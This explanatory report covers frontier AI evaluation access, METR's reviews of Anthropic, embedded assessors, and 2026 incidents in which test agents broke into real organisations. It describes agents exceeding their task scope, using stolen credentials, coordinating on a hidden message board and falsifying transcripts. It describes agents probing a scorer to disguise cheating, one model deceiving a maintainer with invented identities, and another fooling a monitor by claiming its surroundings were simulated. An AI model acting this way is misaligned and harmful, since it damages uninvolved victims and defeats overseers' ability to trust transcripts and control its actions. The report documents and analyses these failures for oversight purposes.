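Harder tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One AI company dismissed this concern and suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet.

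The complaints about time were not new. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They propose three levels of access, partly to clarify the European Union's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it:

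- At the first level, testers send requests to the model, read its answers and get minimal information about it. This may be enough for a minor update.
- At the second, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and get substantial information about its training and safeguards. This would suit a significant jump in ability.
- At the third, they can examine all its internal workings and train it further. Charnock and colleagues suggest this for step changes in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the result.

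Mythos Preview and Astra would presumably qualify for the third level, which testers also need if they want to train a copy of a model to check for deliberate failure.

Companies have reasons to be careful with outside testers. A dishonest tester given a version of the model that rarely refuses requests could use it for a real attack, and someone who tests for several companies might reveal one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with the methods other industries use for auditors, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms. These methods take staff time, which is scarce just before a launch.

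Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies, and he sees the short testing windows and limited access as consequences of that dependence. It could also affect the results, because testers may worry that publishing a harsh verdict will jeopardize their access to the next model. Readers can't tell how often testers have softened a report for that reason.

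### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best public check on a developer's candour comes from outsiders who have read both the public and private versions of its account. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report claiming, among other things, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR published its assessment of that claim on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review covers misalignment rather than hacking ability, but it is good evidence of how much a public report can leave out.

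METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they wouldn't, the reassuring conclusion could become wrong as soon as a more capable model appeared, perhaps without anyone noticing.

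Anthropic had also withheld some examples from the public version, and after reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic did disclose that its monitoring missed some use of AI agents and could be disabled in simple ways. It withheld the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data, which is sensible because the monitored models might otherwise learn how to avoid the monitoring. But the public report still gave a more favorable impression than the full one, and Anthropic could have corrected this by describing how serious the weaknesses were without explaining how they worked.

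Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording and a point of method but none of its conclusions. The review is critical enough to suggest that the veto had little effect here, though a veto can influence reviewers even if nobody uses it.

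METR got much deeper access for its next project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published two papers on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

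METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It saw far more in November than in October, when it saw a single document and could publish everything it wrote, but readers of the November review had to take most of the best evidence on trust.

### Assessors inside the companies

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now let some outside assessors work on their premises. Apollo Research had argued for this in September in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It pointed out that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and a tester can't examine those through a connection to the finished product.

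Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR and compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. The team has six members, company hardware and workspace, and can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require what it calls narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. The November redactions covered so much of the key evidence that they don't look especially narrow.

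In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are considerably more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually clear account of the terms of an outside assessment. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to study OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish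 any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one of them.

Transluce also has some real protections. It will publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it, and can disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

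Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

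Critics say the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

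The critics are right that OpenAI has walked back Altman's commitment. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees with the critics, but he welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to start it. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, which looks to him like a contractor and whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

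All four assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring during training and internal use. These subjects matter after the Hugging Face break-in, but the assessors won't check the hacking scores in OpenAI's system cards. Readers still depend on the company for those scores, and on testers with the older, shorter kind of access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors inside a company also need employees to talk to them frankly. OpenAI said on 9 October, five weeks before it announced its programme, that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking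 out".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a legitimate confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Outsiders can't settle it without seeing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Whoever is right, anyone at OpenAI deciding whether to tell an assessor something unwelcome will remember that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved an assessor.

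The new rules might help a little, because employees OpenAI approved in advance can now talk to assessors without guessing whether they are allowed to. But NPR reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. So an employee worried about OpenAI's conduct can't raise it with Apollo privately. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the programme's conditions unacceptable.

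### The reasons for withholding detail

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Another reason to withhold test tasks is to keep them out of training data.

Security is a strong reason to withhold a narrow class of information. Nobody outside the company and the affected software projects needs a working description of an unpatched flaw, and a detailed list of gaps in monitoring would help people exploit them. But security is a poor reason to leave out most of what an honest report needs, such as the model version, the number of attempts, the budget and whether the safeguards were on. These facts don't teach anyone how to break into a network, and the AI Security Institute published all of them for Zero Energy.

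The commercial reason for withholding details is harder to judge. A training method that speeds up research could be worth a great deal to a rival, and anyone who worries about the pace of AI development has some reason to want it kept secret. But the company that benefits from secrecy also decides what counts as commercially sensitive, so it can easily withhold too much.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies should let competitors see more. Social and legal barriers make it hard for rival companies to share details privately, so their researchers learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications, which are often too vague to copy. Publishing the evidence also lets scientists outside the industry join the discussion, and it exposes weak evaluators, since nobody can judge an assessor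 who spends a month inside a company and then publishes only a verdict.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication is not enough, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They say the public needs independent auditors who can see those details, as it does for company accounts. The auditors would publish their conclusions and share the full report with the board and sometimes a regulator. To keep auditors independent, they propose standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

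Cotra objects that auditing is premature because the companies' claims are too imprecise to verify. That objection is convincing for her subject, the risk of losing control of AI, where nobody has a settled way to measure the danger. It is weaker for hacking, because an auditor can rerun a cyber range, compare the transcripts with the published score and check that the developer tested the version it released. These checks would catch most of the misleading practices described above without making dangerous details public.

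McCaslin and colleagues suggest a modest version that companies could adopt immediately. A developer that has to omit something sensitive would give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the system card. METR has already done something similar for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), in which it read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed both Anthropic's argument and its redactions.

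Such a statement is only as reliable as the information the company provides. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

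## What happened when models broke into real systems during tests?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AISI disclosed that models had attacked real people or organisations during tests. In several cases the testers took months to find out.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had its first warning about six weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent (a copy of a model working through a task with tools) communicating with other agents on an improvised message board. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board during a hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test.

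The agents then overloaded an internal service until it failed on 4 July. OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of the service. It removed their access and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board. Two groups of employees had already seen it, so the failure was partly one of internal communication.

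Isolation failed again on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing compromised part of the production infrastructure that serves Hugging Face's users. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and the agents expected Hugging Face to have information that would help them pass.

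Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without knowing where it came from. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work, so they switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai. When Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, it attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but could not identify the model (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

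The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity. A day later, it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

OpenAI disclosed this quickly once it had made the connection, but its first account left out a lot. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" and credited its security team with discovering the activity. The announcement did not mention the warnings in May and June. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. The full sequence of dates appeared only in the technical report on 26 August.

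According to the August report, agents had also used Hugging Face users' credentials without permission on 13 and 26 May, although OpenAI found no evidence linking the second episode to the July break-in. The report also describes a July attack on OpenAI itself, in which agents could read 956 secrets stored in its systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post from the same day, it writes "should have". That seems fairer, because two weeks before the break-in, responders had correctly identified what the agents were doing.

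### Anthropic's search of its records

The review that Anthropic began on 23 July covered 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Four of the six had the same target, so Anthropic counted three incidents. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review, began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

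In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July account did not mention.

In the second incident, Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose database the model then entered. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. None of the victims had noticed. A small business would probably miss such an intrusion too, since even a security company did.

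Anthropic found the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target in January, and then searched a far larger set of about 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

This is fairly reassuring, but an AI reviewer can be fooled. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

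### The UK institute, Meta and Google

AISI's incident began on 25 July, during 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

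AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour and disclosed the incident on 4 August. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring the test itself as it ran.

Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August, after The Information reported it (Fortune (2026)). An unnamed source told Mann that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had broken into a company and changed its internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Huo (2026) called Meta's public statement "very brief and vague" (*Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*).

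Google's case took longer to come out. On 18 September, Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models had broken into three companies in May. The models reportedly took no information, Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. Sabin (2026) points out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the only large developers that hadn't disclosed such a lapse. In *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping the incidents quiet for months. The four-month gap alone doesn't prove that, because Google may not have known about them right away. But Anthropic had publicly urged other developers on 30 July to search their records, so Google had good reason to look at least seven weeks before it confirmed the incidents.

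### Who noticed first, and how long it took

The table counts the delay from the start of the break-in or attack to the first public account of it.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | First public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days until OpenAI came forward |
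| Anthropic, first three | From April | Anthropic, searching old records in July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | Anthropic, gathering records for METR in August | September | More than 7 months |
| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI's security team | 4 August | 10 days |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August, after a press report | Unclear |
| Google | May | Unclear | 18 September, after a press report | About 4 months |

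The public heard about incidents within days when someone noticed something odd while watching a live system, but it took months when the only evidence was in a tester's old records. Six cases are too few to prove much, and the table can't include incidents that nobody has found. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, said that "there are victims of these models we might not know about", as quoted in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

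The cases are also not fully independent, because Irregular, the security firm that later tested GPT-6 Astra, supplied the test environments in all of Anthropic's incidents as well as Meta's and Google's. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reports that Irregular told Reuters Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as the one Anthropic had disclosed. Sharing a specialist supplier saves developers a lot of work, but one mistake can then affect several of them at once. Apparently, none of these three developers noticed the problem while the tests were running.

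Irregular added in early August that there were "no current open issues". Google's incidents became public about six weeks later. The statement may have been accurate if Irregular meant that it had fixed the fault, but Irregular did not say in it how many organisations the fault had already affected.

### Faulty tests or misaligned models?

The companies and outside experts disagree about what went wrong. One explanation is that testers ran dangerous software in badly prepared environments. The other is that the models were misaligned, meaning they would do things their developers didn't want. Better isolation would solve the first problem, but a misaligned model could still cause harm anywhere it had the opportunity.

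Thallam takes the first view, arguing that the models at OpenAI and Anthropic did not outsmart the people overseeing them and that long-standing security standards could have prevented the failures. Anthropic also leaned this way in July, when it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Both statements were false in practice, so Claude could arguably have mistaken real companies for part of the exercise.

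By September Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the original transcripts with different evidence. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, favouring whatever interpretation let them continue.

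Anthropic had taken some comfort from a July finding that its newest model stopped when it realised its target was real. But the same model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its earlier good behaviour may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was more responsive to clues that it wasn't authorised to attack, and attacked much less often when the researchers added them.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of its situation as fake. Because the scenario really was fake, these percentages can't establish how often the models would attack real systems, but they are better evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless.

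Part of the reason may be that Anthropic released a version of Mythos 5 trained without some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. A version trained with them did slightly better in alignment tests, but employees found the released version much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so its incident is hard to explain as a failure of isolation. The test still had faults. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a badly written prompt led them to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise legitimately. AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

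OpenAI describes its own incident as a combination of misaligned behaviour and missing safeguards. Its ExploitGym evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from this unsolved group. The agents rarely gave up, and some had learned during training that cheating worked, because OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded it. When OpenAI later tested its models with the software and instructions its customers get, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI produced this figure itself, using a test it designed after the incident.

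The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI quotes other agents that saw the same messages, called the activity unethical and refused to take part. These refusals make it hard to argue that the agents that joined couldn't have known the attack was wrong.

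Wijk and colleagues also interpret the motive differently from OpenAI. OpenAI first said that the models wanted the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check the agents were worried about. In August, OpenAI mentioned this motive too, but gave more weight to the search for solutions.

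The agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. More than 7% of the transcripts in the investigators' set contained false output, all of it from small, easily noticed trials. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even so, false output is a problem for evaluators, who depend on transcripts to find out whether a model passed a test honestly. If a model can change its transcript, evaluators also need a separate record that the model can't access.

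The investigation had clear limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, and had to rely for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the work, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. More seriously, the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation, so the public has only OpenAI's account of why nobody acted on the warnings in May and June. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

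The evidence supports both explanations. Thallam's view fits the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google best, since a properly sealed test would have prevented all of them. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) similarly contrasts configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's case, in which an agent got past the controls by itself. But an open connection explains only how a model could reach a real company, not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking one after recognising it as real.

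### What the testers changed

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in every evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It already had such monitors in July and used them on many training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

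OpenAI has also changed how staff respond to alerts. For the most severe ones, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This change may matter more than the monitoring, because on 27 June OpenAI had a genuine alert and a correct explanation for it, but the staff on call let the test continue. Under the new rule, that explanation would have been a reason to stop, if someone had rated the alert as severe.

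Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it describes a new system that blocks an action if a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. It had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and resumed them once it had asked the testers to commit to a set of practices:

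- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester first has the model try to escape, under close supervision, and fixes whatever it finds.
- Someone confirms that the task can be solved.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It tells the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that there is no internet to use.
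- A monitor that knows these limits watches the run and ends it if the model goes beyond them.

The third and fourth practices take almost no effort and address problems that came up in several of the incidents. A false statement about the environment gives the model a reason to ignore evidence that the statement is wrong. A clear instruction still applies if the isolation fails.

AISI is introducing live monitoring and finer controls on network access, and is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). In the United States, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta that calls such misconfigurations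 "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asks for federal standards on containment.

These changes make the same incidents less likely to happen again, but the models keep improving. With current systems, developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and researchers doubt that better security controls will be enough without changes to the models.

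### Should tests have internet access?

Some testers want to give models more access to the outside world, even after these incidents. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that testers must get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" to measure a model's abilities. He and others suggest controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. His point about realism is fair, but his view deserves some extra scrutiny because his company sells such tests and its mistakes contributed to most of these incidents.

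Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, thinks the argument is already over, because models are being tested on the internet "intentionally or not". That describes what went wrong in the summer of 2026, but it is a weak reason to continue, because the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive never agreed to take part in a government test.

Anthropic and AISI have settled on similar compromises. AISI used to allow internet access routinely in this kind of test, and says it didn't reconsider that soon enough as models improved. It now requires a justification each time. Anthropic will consider exceptions for unreleased models if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted limits.

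It seems sensible to test models without internet access first. OpenAI's two Astra models solved Zero Energy that way, and a tester learns little more by connecting a model that has already succeeded. The tester would learn more by connecting a model that failed, because it might have failed for lack of tools and information from the internet. Such a model may also be less dangerous to connect, though a failed test is weak evidence of that.

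Supervision would have to be much faster than it was in July. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then its agents had been taking unsanctioned actions on the internet for up to three days.

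## How do AI companies learn that their models were misused?

AI developers have learned of misuse from their own monitoring, from security firms, and from researchers and journalists who published first. The developer, the victim and the attacker each hold part of the evidence, and several of the best-documented cases became known only because the attackers had left their own servers publicly accessible.

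### What developers find themselves

According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic gets leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators review the activity, try to work out who is behind it and ban the accounts. Anthropic uses the case to improve its safeguards. It shares its findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", so the company decides whether the public hears about a case.

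A developer can catch some operations earlier than anyone else because it can see the attacker preparing, but it often notices only after the damage has started. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand ransoms. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical details with partners before the public knew about the campaign, but the case study omits when Anthropic noticed it and what alerted the company.

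The same report shows that a developer's monitoring can depend on information from outside the company. North Korean workers had been using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. Anthropic discovered many of their accounts through public reporting on the scheme and found more by exchanging information privately with partners.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported the espionage campaign in which an attacker automated 80–90% of the work. The campaign became public on 13 November, according to OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025). Anthropic said suspected Chinese state hackers had tried to break into about 30 targets around the world and had succeeded in a few cases. It said it had detected the campaign in mid-September, about two months before it became public.

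The next report took ten months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hacking cases include:

- a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe
- suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it
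- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted roughly fifty organisations
- a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed to get it
- a lone French-speaking activist who got into at least 14 of 42 political and media targets.

Anthropic disrupted all of these operations, but several of the attackers had already taken a lot of data. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

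Some attackers used stolen API keys, which are credentials that let a program use a model and charge the cost to the key's owner. This makes monitoring harder because the attacker's requests are mixed with a legitimate customer's. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one key for about three weeks. Anthropic doesn't say whether it or the keys' owners noticed first.

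The report gives no exact detection dates for any of the hacking cases, but it does describe how Anthropic found each influence operation. For example, a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

OpenAI has also published threat reports since February 2024, when it and Microsoft described how five groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used ChatGPT. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public dataset of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, gives its highest evidence grade to all five cases and to three more ChatGPT cases from October 2024. It classes all eight as AI assisting a person, whereas most of the operations in Anthropic's September report used AI to carry out or coordinate attacks.

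Company reports are the best source on how attackers use a model, but they are selective. Anthropic says its September cases were the most notable and novel, not typical misuse, so readers can't use them to estimate how much misuse there is or what share Anthropic catches.

Outsiders can sometimes check a company's claims against other evidence. Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Its monitoring could have missed some, but CrowdStrike, a large security company, reached a similar result when it examined attackers' own servers and found that the attackers almost always used older models.

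### What attackers leave behind

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, discovered the theft of Mexican government data while testing new ways to observe hackers online. It found publicly accessible evidence that included the attacker's long conversations with Claude. The attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by Claims Journal.

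Anthropic told Bloomberg that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI, whose models the attacker also used, said that it had identified attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply and that it had banned the accounts. It also thanked Gambit for getting in touch. Neither statement gives a date, so it isn't clear when the accounts were banned or whether either company had noticed the activity before learning of Gambit's findings.

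OpenAI's description is hard to reconcile with Gambit's. The attackers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to process data from 305 internal servers and produce 2,597 reports on it, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government…*. Both companies could be partly right, because a model might refuse to help with a break-in but still summarise a stolen file if it can't tell where the file came from.

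Claude also refused some requests throughout the campaign, and once told the attacker that instructions to hide the activity were a warning sign. These refusals could have triggered an alert in Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's statement mentions the refusals but not whether they did so.

Gambit published its research as it announced its public launch and $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial interest in the story, which is a reason to be careful with its more dramatic claims. But the main finding seems solid, because Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed that they had banned accounts, and Anthropic acknowledged that the attacker had got past Claude's safeguards.

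CrowdStrike made a similar discovery in 2026 when it examined servers that four hacking groups had left openly accessible. The groups had attacked organisations between May and August, mostly using versions of Claude and of DeepSeek's open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of WIRED's story of 21 October, reports that one group compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine healthcare. Another broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia.

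Anthropic didn't comment before WIRED published, and DeepSeek didn't immediately reply, so the story includes neither company's account of when it learned about the groups or whether it had already acted. Anthropic's September report covers the same months, so Anthropic may have caught some of these attackers by then, but WIRED described all four groups as previously unreported.

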